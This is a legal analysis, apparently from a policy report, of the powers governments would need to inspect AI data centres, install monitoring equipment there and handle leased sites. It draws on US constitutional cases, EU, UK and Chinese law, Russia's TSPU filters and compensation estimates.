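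Much would therefore depend on how a court defined the industry. It could define it as data centres, which have long been lightly regulated, or as sites that train frontier AI models, which are newer and arguably more dangerous. Courts have accepted narrow definitions before. The Tenth Circuit distinguished training kennels from dog breeders, and the Fifth Circuit distinguished charter boats from commercial fishing in a case about compulsory tracking devices. In both cases the narrow definition helped the business, but here it could help the government.

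If a court accepted that AI data centres were closely regulated, the scheme would still have to meet the three requirements in *Burger*. National security is plainly a substantial interest, though the Kansas ruling suggests that a court would want evidence that data centres contribute to the security risk. A statute could limit inspectors' discretion by fixing the number of visits. The mining law in *Dewey* required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines. Kansas based how often it inspected a kennel on that kennel's past results, and the judge accepted that part of the scheme.

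The need to inspect without a warrant would be the hardest point to prove. A host can stop a training run in seconds and an administrator in another city can delete the logs, whereas a building owner cannot hide faulty wiring overnight. Putting a guard on the records, as suggested in *Patel*, would not prevent this. But inspectors could obtain a warrant before the first visit without warning the host, so the speed of deletion is a better argument for getting warrants early than for going without them.

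A US court would probably require a warrant today for a routine AI inspection of a data centre whose operator does not consent. A comprehensive licensing scheme might eventually change that, but legislators would still be unwise to rely on an exception to the warrant requirement. A warrant procedure adds fairly little work, and a court could strike down a scheme without one after years of inspections.

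### What a warrant would need to state

According to *Barlow's*, a warrant assures the owner that a statute authorises the inspection and that the business was chosen under a plan with specific neutral criteria. It also states what the inspectors may examine. If Congress passed the hypothetical statute on sites with more than 10,000 chips, a warrant for the 100 MW campus might contain the following entries.

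| Point | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The section of the statute that authorises the inspection |
| Reason for choosing the site | It has more than 10,000 AI chips, and its yearly inspection is due |
| Places | Data halls, loading docks and spare-parts stores |
| Physical checks | Reading the labels on 300 servers drawn by lot on arrival, and opening up to 30 of them |
| Records | Chip inventory, deliveries and repairs; names of customers renting more than a stated number of chips |
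| Excluded material | Models, training data and customers' files |
| Time | Working hours, for up to four days, starting within ten days of the order |
| People | Inspectors with credentials, two engineers, and an escort if the host wants one |

The Idaho court's order against Barlow's firm is a partial template. It allowed inspection during regular working hours or at other reasonable times, let employees accompany the inspectors and forbade the firm to interfere. But it described what could be inspected very broadly, including "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bore on workplace safety. The government's application had not described its inspection programme or explained how the firm fitted into it, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the order was equivalent to a warrant. An inspectorate should therefore attach its selection plan to its application.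 It should also list the records it wants, because the Court thought the limits of a search mattered particularly where documents were involved.

The warrant should state how the inspectors will choose servers without naming them, so that nobody who sees it early can prepare the sample.

The inspectorate should apply for a warrant before the first visit wherever it expects to be refused entry. The federal workplace-safety agency's 1972 manual advised inspectors to do this when an employer had shown that it would refuse entry, although a later edition dropped the advice. A warrant in the form above would not cover leaving a camera or meter behind, which raises separate questions about installation and the taking of private property.

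### Entering the building and reading customers' data

An inspector with a warrant for the data hall may still be unable to read anything on the servers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, describes the protections that large cloud providers offer. Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, and Google encrypts stored customer content by default. Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and on the network. Amazon and Microsoft also offer confidential computing, which protects data during use as well by having the chip process it in an isolated environment that the cloud company cannot look into.

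Lu thinks the government can probably require providers to report objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Under the US third-party doctrine, people generally have less constitutional protection for information they give to a company. She argues that the doctrine may cover usage figures but should not cover encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts data has taken steps to keep it private even from the provider. Forcing the provider to give access to that content could then be an unconstitutional search of the customer's data. A provider that examines its customers' data only because the government tells it to might also count as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply even if no official handled the data.

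Standard contracts may not solve the problem. Terms of service often say that a provider can disclose information, but Lu thinks that whether a customer has really consented depends on how clear and specific the terms are.

Lu's example of a rule that crosses the line is a US proposal of January 2024, made under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. It would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large AI models that might help with cyberattacks, along with each customer's name, address, payment source and IP addresses. A provider can take these details from its own accounts. But the proposal included no method for judging what a model could do, and Lu fears that providers would have had to examine the model or its training data to find out.

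She also raises a free-speech objection. If courts treat computer code as expression, an order to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment by forcing the provider to express something it may disagree with. This argument is more ambitious than the one about searches. Neither an order to hand over existing logs nor a count of servers would raise this objection. Her conclusions are also predictions about monitoring rules that the United States does not have.

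Lu's distinction suggests that an inspectorate at the campus should first demand the chip inventory and the list of large customers. These are the host's business records, and a regulator would need them to check compliance with the November export rule. The models and training data needed for re-running work may belong to a customer. An inspectorate that wants these should seek separate authority, notify the customer where possible, and not assume that the warrant for the building covers them.

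### European Union powers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance if the provider's documents are not enough. The Commission can ask for access through an application programming interface (a channel that lets one program send requests to another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The article does not provide for entry to premises. The Commission might argue that an inspector at the data centre is one of those means, but the argument would be weak because EU law generally authorises entry explicitly. For example, Article 69 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission enter and seal the premises of very large online platforms.

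The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 places the duty to give access on the model's provider, so a landlord or operator that only houses the chips has no obligation under it.

Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections and to enter premises that an "economic operator" uses for its business. Each state decides whether the authority can act directly or has to apply to a court. The AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it also gave the Commission's AI Office the same powers where one company develops both a general-purpose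 model and the system built on it. These powers could therefore cover a chatbot company's leased hall at the campus if the company runs the chatbot there.

However, inspectors enter to find out whether an AI system complies with the AI Act, which is a narrower purpose than AI monitoring. That might justify seizing test records or examining how a system works, but probably not taking an inventory of every chip on the campus. A company that only rents out space or supplies electricity may not be an economic operator, since the term mainly covers those who make, import or distribute products. The Act also generally excludes research and development before a system or model goes on the market, which is when a regulator worried about secret training would most want to visit.

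NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, explicitly covers data centres. Article 32 lets authorities carry out on-site inspections and random checks at "essential entities", which include large data-centre and cloud providers. Medium-sized providers usually fall under Article 33, which allows on-site inspections only after some indication that the provider has broken the rules. Because NIS2 is a directive, inspectors have to rely on the national laws that implement it. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass those laws, and many were late.

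An inspector under NIS2 may examine access controls, backup power and protection against hackers. The inspection could easily take them past 8,900 servers, but the directive does not mention counting servers to check a limit on AI training, which would be a different purpose. Recital 35 also excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, which might be where AI monitoring most needs inspection powers. A developer that trains models only in its own building may therefore not be a data-centre provider under the directive.

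### British and Chinese powers

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 give inspectors a fairly strong right of entry. Under regulation 16, they can enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy documents, examine equipment and carry out tests. The regulations cover designated operators of essential services and certain digital services, including cloud computing, but did not originally cover data centres as a separate category.

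The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add them. As introduced, it covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. It would cover a British equivalent of the 100 MW campus in either case, avoiding the gap in NIS2. The bill had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. An inspectorate could not rely on its data-centre provisions until Parliament had passed them and ministers had brought them into force.

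The bill's purpose is again security and resilience. An inspector could ask whether an attacker might steal a model from the site, but a question about how much computing went into training it would be hard to connect to that purpose. The bill would also let ministers give directions when a threat to a regulated network or information system endangers national security. This power might come closer to AI monitoring, but an owner's decision to train a dangerous model on a well-protected network would not obviously count as a threat to that network.

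China's police have broader access. The Ministry of Public Security's rules on internet security inspections, in force since 1 November 2018, expressly cover companies that provide internet data centres. At least two officers must attend, with police identification and an inspection notice from a public security authority at county level or above, but they don't need a court warrant. They can enter offices and machine rooms, question managers, copy relevant information and test security measures. They also check whether the data centre company has recorded the identities of customers who rent servers or keep their own there. These records are close to the customer list that an AI inspectorate would want.

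These rules were written for network security and do not mention AI training or chip counts. Police may use what they learn only for network security. Chinese authorities might interpret that term broadly enough to cover some AI monitoring, but the rules do not establish a right to inspect for it. Amendments to the underlying Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, so anyone relying on the 2018 rules should check that they still apply unchanged.

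## Legal powers to install equipment and keep it there

Leaving a camera or network tap in a data centre is legally harder than inspecting the site, because the device keeps collecting information after the inspectors leave and occupies someone else's property.

In US law, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches apply to the information a device collects, while the Fifth Amendment applies to the space the device occupies. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to block such a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A host that proves a taking should therefore expect money rather than the removal of the device, provided that a statute authorised the device.

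Courts have made private companies accept surveillance equipment in criminal investigations. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials. The government had to pay the company's usual rates. But the order lasted at most 20 days and rested on probable cause to believe that somebody was using the telephones for illegal gambling. The ruling therefore offers little support for requiring a permanent device at a data centre where no crime is suspected.

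### Small boxes and short visits

The leading case on installed equipment is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp* (1982). Jean Loretto bought an apartment building in New York in 1971 and later discovered that a cable company had put equipment on the roof. The main cable was less than half an inch thick and about 30 feet long. State law forbade landlords to interfere with such installations, and a state commission had set the normal payment to landlords at a one-time fee of $1. New York's highest court found no taking, partly because the equipment did Loretto little economic harm.

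The justices reversed that decision six to three. They held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, no matter how small it is or how much it benefits the public. The majority estimated that the equipment filled a little over 1.5 cubic feet (roughly the volume of an ordinary rack server) but said the volume didn't matter.

This rule would still apply if a contractor owned the monitoring hardware, since the cable on Loretto's roof also belonged to a private company. A government also could not rely on the argument that hosts are free to leave the business. New York's law applied only to rented buildings, so Loretto could have avoided the cable by no longer renting out hers. The majority rejected this argument because it would also let the state requisition apartments as government offices.

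An installation can count as permanent even if it may eventually be removed. Justice Blackmun pointed out in his dissent that the cable had to stay only while the building remained residential and the company wanted it there, but the majority still treated it as permanent. A device that must stay for as long as a site has more than 10,000 AI chips would probably count too, whereas a camera that inspectors put up for a two-week inventory probably would not.

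The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al* (2021) extended the rule from equipment to people. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al* (2021). The Court found a taking, again by six votes to three, although the organisers left nothing behind. The length of an appropriation now affects only the amount of compensation, as Runkel explains in *SCOTUS*. The ruling matters for monitoring hardware because someone has to come back to check it, perhaps every quarter, and that requires a right to enter private property.

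OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* sets out the majority's exceptions. A single unauthorised trespass is not a taking, and neither is access that owners have always had to tolerate. The majority put reasonable searches in this second group because owners never had a right to exclude officials conducting them. The government should therefore owe no compensation for visits under a valid administrative warrant.

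The remaining exception covers access in exchange for a government benefit, such as a permit. The access condition must have an "essential nexus" with the purpose of the regulation and be roughly proportional to it. The majority expected most health and safety inspections to qualify. Justice Breyer, dissenting, was less sure. Lewis & Clark Law School lists some of the schemes he worried about, including food inspection and preschool licensing. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) also called the ruling's effect on environmental and health inspections unclear.

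AI data centres fit this exception poorly at present because they don't need a federal AI permit to which the government could attach the condition. The argument that permission to do business is itself the benefit failed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where a federal marketing programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Court did not accept that selling raisins was a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. *Per Se Non-Takings* (Davidson and Mulvaney) also cites the case for the point that the automatic rule protects movable property. A tenant could therefore invoke the rule for its servers even if the landlord owns the building.

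No court appears to have treated regulatory equipment left inside a building as a long, reasonable search that falls under the exception for searches. A government lawyer might make that argument for a permanent camera, but it is hard to reconcile with *Loretto*.

### Three designs for the same device

An inspectorate that wanted to record how much computing each hall at the 100 MW campus does could bolt its own monitoring device to the host's racks, make the host buy one, or require the function in every new chip. These approaches could produce much the same data, but a court would probably analyse them differently.

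A government-owned box is the clearest taking, because it is fixed in place and the host can't move it or use the space without permission. The inspectorate would have to pay rent, but it would control the box's design, keys and repairs, and that control might be worth far more than the rent.

Requiring the host to buy a device is probably not an automatic taking. The *Loretto* majority said that states could go on requiring landlords to provide smoke detectors, mailboxes and fire extinguishers. It added in a footnote that a law requiring landlords to provide the cable themselves "might present a different question", because the owner of the equipment can decide where it goes and move it during building work. A court would instead apply the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which governments usually win. The test weighs the economic impact of a rule, its interference with the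 owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

However, owning the device may give the host little control over it if it comes in a sealed case, holds keys that the host may not read and cannot be moved without permission. Loretto's own lawyer argued that a cable she owned would still have been a taking, because the company would have had a right to send its signal through it. The majority did not decide the point. An inspectorate that chooses this design should leave the host as much control as security allows, for example over which rack the device goes in and when technicians service it.

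This distinction is somewhat perverse. Blackmun observed that a landlord who has to accept someone else's cable is better off than one who has to buy and maintain the equipment herself. The second design would likewise cost the host more than the first while giving it a weaker claim to compensation. It would also let the host handle the device before any inspector had seen it.

A function built into new chips does not occupy anyone's property. The law would bind the manufacturer, just as seat belt rules bind carmakers, and the host would buy the chip with the function already in it. The 71,000 chips already at the campus are a harder case because the government would have to compel a software update, and US courts have not settled whether unwanted code on a company's computer counts as a physical occupation.

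If the function could also stop a chip from working, two Second World War cases that the *Loretto* majority discussed would become relevant. In one, the government ordered non-essential gold mines to close, and the Court found no taking because officials never took possession of them. In the other, the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike and directed its operation, and the Court found a taking. Switching off a prohibited training run looks more like closing the gold mines. Using the host's own chips to re-run its declared work for the inspectorate looks more like seizing the coal mine, which is another reason to do the re-runs on separate servers.

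### Trackers in trucks and boats

The Fourth Amendment applies to all three designs. Drivers and fishermen have challenged compulsory monitoring devices in US courts, which decided those cases mainly on search and administrative law grounds rather than as takings.

Most long-distance truck drivers must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. Trucking companies or self-employed drivers pay for it. The Seventh Circuit upheld the requirement in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016). The court treated trucking as a closely regulated industry, so the government did not need warrants. Drivers had been recording the same working hours for decades in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. The device records location only at intervals and only to within about a mile. Congress had ordered the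 department to require the devices and had restricted the use of their data to enforcing motor-carrier safety and related rules.

A federal rule of July 2020 required charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico to buy a GPS device, attach it permanently to the boat and maintain it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The device reported the boat's position even on private trips. Owners challenged the rule, and in *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (2023) the Fifth Circuit set it aside for several violations of administrative law, adding that it "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment. The fisheries agency had relied on a general statute that lets it require equipment on fishing boats, but the court did not think this power extended to the trackers. The reporting programme is not in effect in the Gulf, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Gulf of Mexico Modifications to Charter Vessel and Headboat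 Reporting Requirements*.

Lobstermen in Maine lost a case on similar facts. Their trackers report a boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock, and the crew cannot turn them off, according to Courthouse News. The devices can also record sound, although Maine denies using that feature. A lobsterman who refuses a tracker risks fines, jail and the loss of his licence, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026).

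In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit nevertheless upheld the rule. The court said the searches were "minimally intrusive" and applied to the whole industry without discretion (Noyes, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, 2025). It found that advance notice and narrow data collection were an adequate substitute for a warrant (Mealey's, *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. The rule affects about 1,200 Maine permit holders, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the First Circuit's decision binds only the courts within that circuit.

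*Thompson* is a weaker precedent for AI monitoring than it looks. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated, which a data-centre owner would strongly dispute. The state conceded that the tracking was a search. A government would probably have to concede the same about monitoring hardware, especially since the Supreme Court held in 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google. National Law Review's *Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Extends Fourth Amendment Protection to Location Data* says the reasoning may extend to other detailed digital records. But the justices were concerned about the intimate details that a phone's movements reveal, and a chip that sits in a rack for four years reveals very little about anyone's private life.

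The biggest difference between the truck and charter-boat rules may be the statute that authorised each. An agency that ordered AI monitoring hardware under a general cybersecurity or export-control power would be in much the same position as the fisheries agency in the Gulf. Congress would do better to pass a statute naming the types of device, the sites, the data and the permitted uses. The type of data would also matter, because a device that counts chip-hours resembles the truck log, while a tap that copies traffic between chips is far more intrusive than anything these courts approved.

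Congress should also let the host object before anyone installs the equipment. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), in a brief for the lobstermen that it later withdrew, complained that Maine had given them no chance for precompliance review. Surprise would not make a meter more effective, since the host will know about it for years. A hearing a few weeks before installation would burden the inspectorate very little and remove one of the host's best objections.

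### A government office inside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the country's operating nuclear power plants. Section 50.70 of its regulations requires each plant's owner to give them a rent-free office for their exclusive use, with heating, light, electrical outlets and cleaning. The suggested size is 250 square feet (about 23 square metres) for a site with one reactor. The owner must also give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to identification and safety checks. The owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

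This arrangement would transfer to a data centre quite easily in practice. Two desks and a locked cabinet would take up little space on a 100 MW campus, and a resident inspector could attend the roughly 17 repairs a week that break a seal. The legal comparison is much weaker. Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires a federal licence, so the office is a condition of a benefit in the sense of *Cedar Point*. Without a licensing system for AI data centres, a rent-free government office would look more like the requisitioned apartments in *Loretto*. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations in May 2025, so anyone copying the wording should check the current version.

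### Russia's filters in private networks

Russia has put state-controlled equipment into private networks with far fewer legal obstacles. Under a law that took effect in November 2019, internet providers must install filtering devices known by their Russian initials, TSPU. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, supplies the devices and controls them remotely. Customer traffic passes through them, so the regulator can block or slow a service without asking or telling the provider.

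Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, measured how far the devices had spread. They sent fragmented data to internet addresses in Russia and looked for the unusual way TSPU devices handle fragments. They found more than a million addresses behind the devices, in 650 separately run networks. About 70% of the addresses were within two network steps of a device, so much of the equipment sat close to customers rather than at a few national gateways. The system went from idea to deployment in three years.

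Officials had presented the law as a way to keep the Russian internet running if foreign countries cut it off. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the devices to slow down Twitter, which had not removed posts the regulator wanted taken down. The filter looked for "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, and at first also slowed other sites whose names contained that string, such as microsoft.com and reddit.com. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities blocked Facebook, Instagram and many independent news sites.

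For AI monitoring, this is decent evidence that a determined state can equip hundreds of private networks within a few years, but a filter on a provider's network is much simpler to fit than taps on the 71,000 links between chips at one campus. Russian providers also need a state licence and have little hope of winning in court, yet Roskomnadzor has accused some of them of routing traffic around the devices.

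The abuses give the hosts a stronger argument. Once the devices were installed, the regulator could repurpose them by changing a setting, without another visit or new consent. An AI inspectorate could do the same with any device that can interrupt traffic, such as one that enforces the bandwidth limits Scher and Thiergart favour. A splitter that only copies light cannot block traffic, and a power meter cannot read messages. Where hardware needs to intervene, the law should require outside approval for each software change and let the host verify which version is running.

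### What compensation would cover

When a US court finds a taking, it normally awards the market value of what the owner lost, regardless of what the government gained. A host therefore can't charge more because a device's information is vital to national security. For a monitoring device, the loss would include the space, the power capacity and any damage from drilling or cabling. Compensation for downtime and escorts is less certain, and courts usually exclude lost business profits, so a statute should state whether the government will pay for these.

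Suppose the inspectorate installs one cabinet of its own equipment in a leased hall at the campus. The cabinet uses 10 kilowatts, including cooling. Data-centre space rents for $180 per kilowatt per month, excluding electricity, which costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The installation takes 50 eight-chip servers out of service for two hours, at $2 per chip-hour, and needs 40 hours of an escort's time at $75 an hour. All these figures are assumptions.

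| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power capacity | 10 kW × $180 × 12 months | $21,600 a year |
| Electricity | 10 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 | About $7,000 a year |
| Downtime | 50 servers × 8 chips × 2 hours × $2 | $1,600 once |
| Escorts | 40 hours × $75 | $3,000 once |

The government would owe about $33,200 for the first year and $28,600 for each year after. The host might ask for much more because, if the campus has no spare power, those 10 kilowatts could have run seven more chips, bringing in about $123,000 a year. A court would probably base compensation on the rent, since the market price of space already reflects what people can earn with it.

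Any effect on the chips would cost far more than the cabinet. If a device slowed all 71,000 chips by 1%, the host would lose 6.2 million chip-hours a year, worth $12.4 million. Whether the host could recover that money might depend on who owned the device. If the government owned it, the host could argue that the occupation had damaged the rest of its property, a kind of damage that courts sometimes compensate. If the host owned it, *Penn Central* would probably apply, and a 1% loss would almost certainly be too small to count as a taking.

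Governments sometimes choose to pay for monitoring equipment. Maine gave its lobstermen trackers and three years of mobile data, although Reason reports that the federal money is running out and that the lobstermen fear they will have to cover the cost. An AI programme could have the same problem, because devices that must stay in place for decades need funding for just as long.

A government might also claim that it owes nothing. Davidson and Mulvaney show that US courts have often refused compensation in cases of emergency, law enforcement or national security. For example, Justia's *When Property is Taken* recounts that the army destroyed private property in Manila as it retreated during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation. These precedents might cover a device that inspectors install overnight to stop an imminent attack. They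 would be difficult to apply to a meter that stays for ten years, and a programme that budgets for compensation wouldn't need to rely on them.

### Trade secrets

A host may care more about the information the equipment collects than about the floor space it takes up. Frank Thompson, the lobsterman in the Maine case, had spent 60 years finding good places to fish and did not want to share them. AI companies have begun to make a similar argument about their data.

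California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish general information about their training data, including where it came from, who owns it and how they collected it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the information was a trade secret and that forced publication was an uncompensated taking. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in June, when *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) reviewed the dispute.

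xAI's theory has some support in earlier cases. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority reasoned that publishing a secret destroys its whole value, while the other reached the same result through *Penn Central*. Musser expects AI companies to bring more of these claims, because copyright and patents protect trained models poorly and secrecy is often all they have.

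*Monsanto* also contains much of the reply. Pesticide makers had to submit secret data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register their products. The Court found a potential taking only for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Companies that submitted data after Congress changed the terms got the benefit of registration and had no reasonable expectation of further secrecy. Some scholars object that a government may not demand a company's secrets as a condition of a licence, so this reply is not secure. Musser also recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure, so the court struck down the whole statute instead of ordering the state to pay.

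These disputes concern publication or use by competitors, whereas monitoring hardware would send data to an inspectorate that need not publish anything. A host that shares a secret with a regulator under a duty of confidence still has the secret. The claim would become serious if the data leaked or another agency used it for something else. Musser suggests that regulators could avoid promising secrecy so that they can publish later if needed. That would be a mistake here, though it may suit a consumer-information law, because without a promise of confidentiality even willing hosts would have good reason to resist the equipment.

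The inspectorate can reduce the risk further by collecting less. A meter that counts chip-hours holds no training data, but a network tap could capture pieces of the model. The tap's recordings should therefore stay in a locked room at the site, and the inspectors should take away only the result of their check.

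## Leased and shared sites

At many AI data centres, the company that controls the chips rents all or part of the building, so an order addressed to one party may not give access to areas that another controls.

### Who controls what

The simplest arrangement is a whole-building lease. According to *Behind the Walls of a Digital Palace* (Booth, 2024), a guide for property lawyers, the landlord provides the space and an agreed amount of power, and may bring a fibre-optic cable to an inside wall. The tenant does almost everything else, including designing the network and bringing in the servers.

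In colocation, each customer has its own locked cabinet, cage or suite. Booth compares the building to a hotel, because customers pay for services as much as for space. They usually get a licence to use the space rather than a lease, which would give them a legal interest in the property. The table also covers managed hosting, where a contractor runs the customer's servers, and cloud rental.

| Arrangement | Doors | Racks and servers | Power | Network |
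|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-building lease | Tenant, with the landlord often kept out of some areas | Tenant | Landlord up to a handover point, then tenant | Landlord may bring in the fibre; tenant does the rest |
| Colocation | Operator for the building; customer for its own cage | Customer | Operator | Customer inside its cage; operator for shared connections |
| Managed hosting | Operator or hosting contractor | Contractor runs them; customer may own them | Operator | Usually the contractor |
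| Cloud rental | Cloud company, or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company, or its landlord | Cloud company |

The division of responsibility between owner and user varies from contract to contract. Booth notes that contracts often do not state exactly where responsibility passes from one to the other, because that point moves as the equipment changes. An inspectorate should therefore ask for a current floor plan showing who holds each key before it drafts an order.

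### Contract terms that block or permit access

Some leases restrict even the landlord's access. According to Booth, a tenant with very sensitive data may bar anyone it has not approved, even in an emergency, and the strictest leases let the owner into certain areas only in specified kinds of emergency. AI tenants are seeking even stricter terms. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Structuring the Next Generation of Data Centre Tenant Agreements* (2026) describes security schedules that require biometric checks, crash barriers and several security zones. A landlord that voluntarily let an inspector in could breach such a schedule.

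Other terms obstruct equipment without mentioning it. A colocation licence is normally non-transferable, so a customer may have no right to let an inspectorate install a cabinet in its cage. Many data centres arrange their racks in alternating hot and cold aisles. Booth explains that if a customer's equipment disrupts that layout, the owner is no longer responsible for missing its temperature targets. A customer that accepted a bulky tamper-evident enclosure could lose this protection for its other servers.

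Uptime guarantees leave little time to install hardware. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner calls 99.999% availability of power and cooling the minimum standard for AI tenants, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A two-hour shutdown to fit a meter would use up 23 years of that allowance. The operator can avoid a shutdown if the servers have two power feeds and electricians work on one at a time. Booth says an operator that misses the target will very rarely owe damages on top of the usual credits, though repeated long outages may let the customer leave.

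Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports that contracts now routinely include rights to audit where data is stored and procedures for handling law-enforcement requests. Either could serve as a model for inspections. But if a procedure requires the landlord to tell the tenant about a request, a surprise inspection would be impossible, so a statute should override that requirement for a limited time.

A willing colocation customer might need very little new paperwork. It can already order extra services, such as help installing equipment, on a form that becomes part of its agreement. Large customers often sign one master agreement for many sites, so changing that agreement could settle access terms for every site at once. Kurzer and colleagues recommend back-to-back terms where several contracts depend on one another, so that a customer's requirements are repeated in the contracts with suppliers.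 The same technique could put an inspection clause in each contract from the landlord's lease down to the cloud customer's, although it would take years to reach leases already signed.

### An order against the wrong party

Suppose a court orders the landlord of the 100 MW campus to show inspectors every AI chip, but only the tenant has keys to the data halls. US courts generally do not hold people in contempt for failing to do what they cannot do. The landlord would have complied as far as it could, and the tenant would not have disobeyed the order, since it was not addressed to the tenant.

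An inspectorate would also be unwise to rely on a landlord's consent. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. Although a hotel room is a temporary home and *Stoner* was a criminal case, Booth's hotel comparison suggests that the manager of a colocation site may likewise be unable to consent for a customer with a locked cage. A warrant should identify each separately controlled room and cage and give a reason for entering it.

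A British telecommunications case shows that suing the landowner can also be a mistake. Cornerstone, a mobile-phone mast company, asked a tribunal for rights over a site owned by Compton Beauchamp Estates. But Vodafone already had a mast there and occupied the site. Under the UK's rules only the occupier could grant the rights, so Cornerstone's claim against the estate failed, and the UK Supreme Court (2022) dismissed its appeal. At the campus, a similar rule would require the inspectorate to start with the tenant, even though the landlord owns the building.

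### Naming the duty-holder

California has tried to solve this problem for energy reporting. AB 1577, signed on 21 September 2026, requires data centres with at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity to report their energy use and equipment to the state's energy commission. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026). The "owner or operator" must report, which the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) defines as whoever is responsible for overseeing the entire facility's daily operations, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there.

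The definition excludes an owner that only collects rent. A tenant that leases and runs a whole building must report. At a colocation site, the company running the building must report, and its customers cannot divide the duty among themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1577 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) shows that in June the bill still placed the reporting duty on the "owner" alone. The final wording is better because a landlord with no staff on site may not have the figures.

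The definition could fail where nobody oversees the whole facility. If the campus had three halls, each run by a different tenant, and the landlord only maintained the grounds, each tenant could say it was responsible for only one hall. The law defines a data centre as a facility "or part of a facility", so the commission might answer that each hall is itself a data centre. An AI statute could avoid the argument by making the landlord the duty-holder until the landlord identifies in writing who runs each part of the site.

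Making one party responsible also works better for energy reporting than for chip monitoring. The company that runs a building knows how much power the building uses, but a colocation operator may not know what is inside a customer's servers. AB 1577 does not require chip counts or customer lists, and it gives the commission no right to enter a site or install equipment. It offers a way to identify the party responsible for a building, but a statute on AI monitoring would also need to name the party responsible for the chips.

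The safest approach would be to give each duty to the party able to perform it. The operator would admit inspectors, escort them and supply power. Whoever controls the chips would open the cages and servers and provide the serial numbers. The landlord would allow cables and brackets on the structure. None of them should be able to refuse by citing a private contract, and each should be liable only for its own duties.

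### How the UK compels owners to accept telecoms equipment

The UK's Electronic Communications Code, in Schedule 3A to the *Communications Act 2003*, lets telecoms companies seek rights to install equipment on someone else's property, keep it there, enter to maintain it and connect it to a power supply. An AI inspectorate could not use the Code, because these rights are available only to companies approved by Ofcom, the communications regulator, and only for a communications network or the infrastructure for one.

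The procedure starts with a written notice. Part 4 of *The electronic communications code* requires the telecoms company to state the right it wants, the land involved and all other terms. The company must also give information about alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation, and consider using it before going to court. If the recipient refuses, or has not agreed within 28 days, the company can apply for an order. In England and Wales, it applies to the Upper Tribunal (Lands Chamber), which specialises in property disputes.

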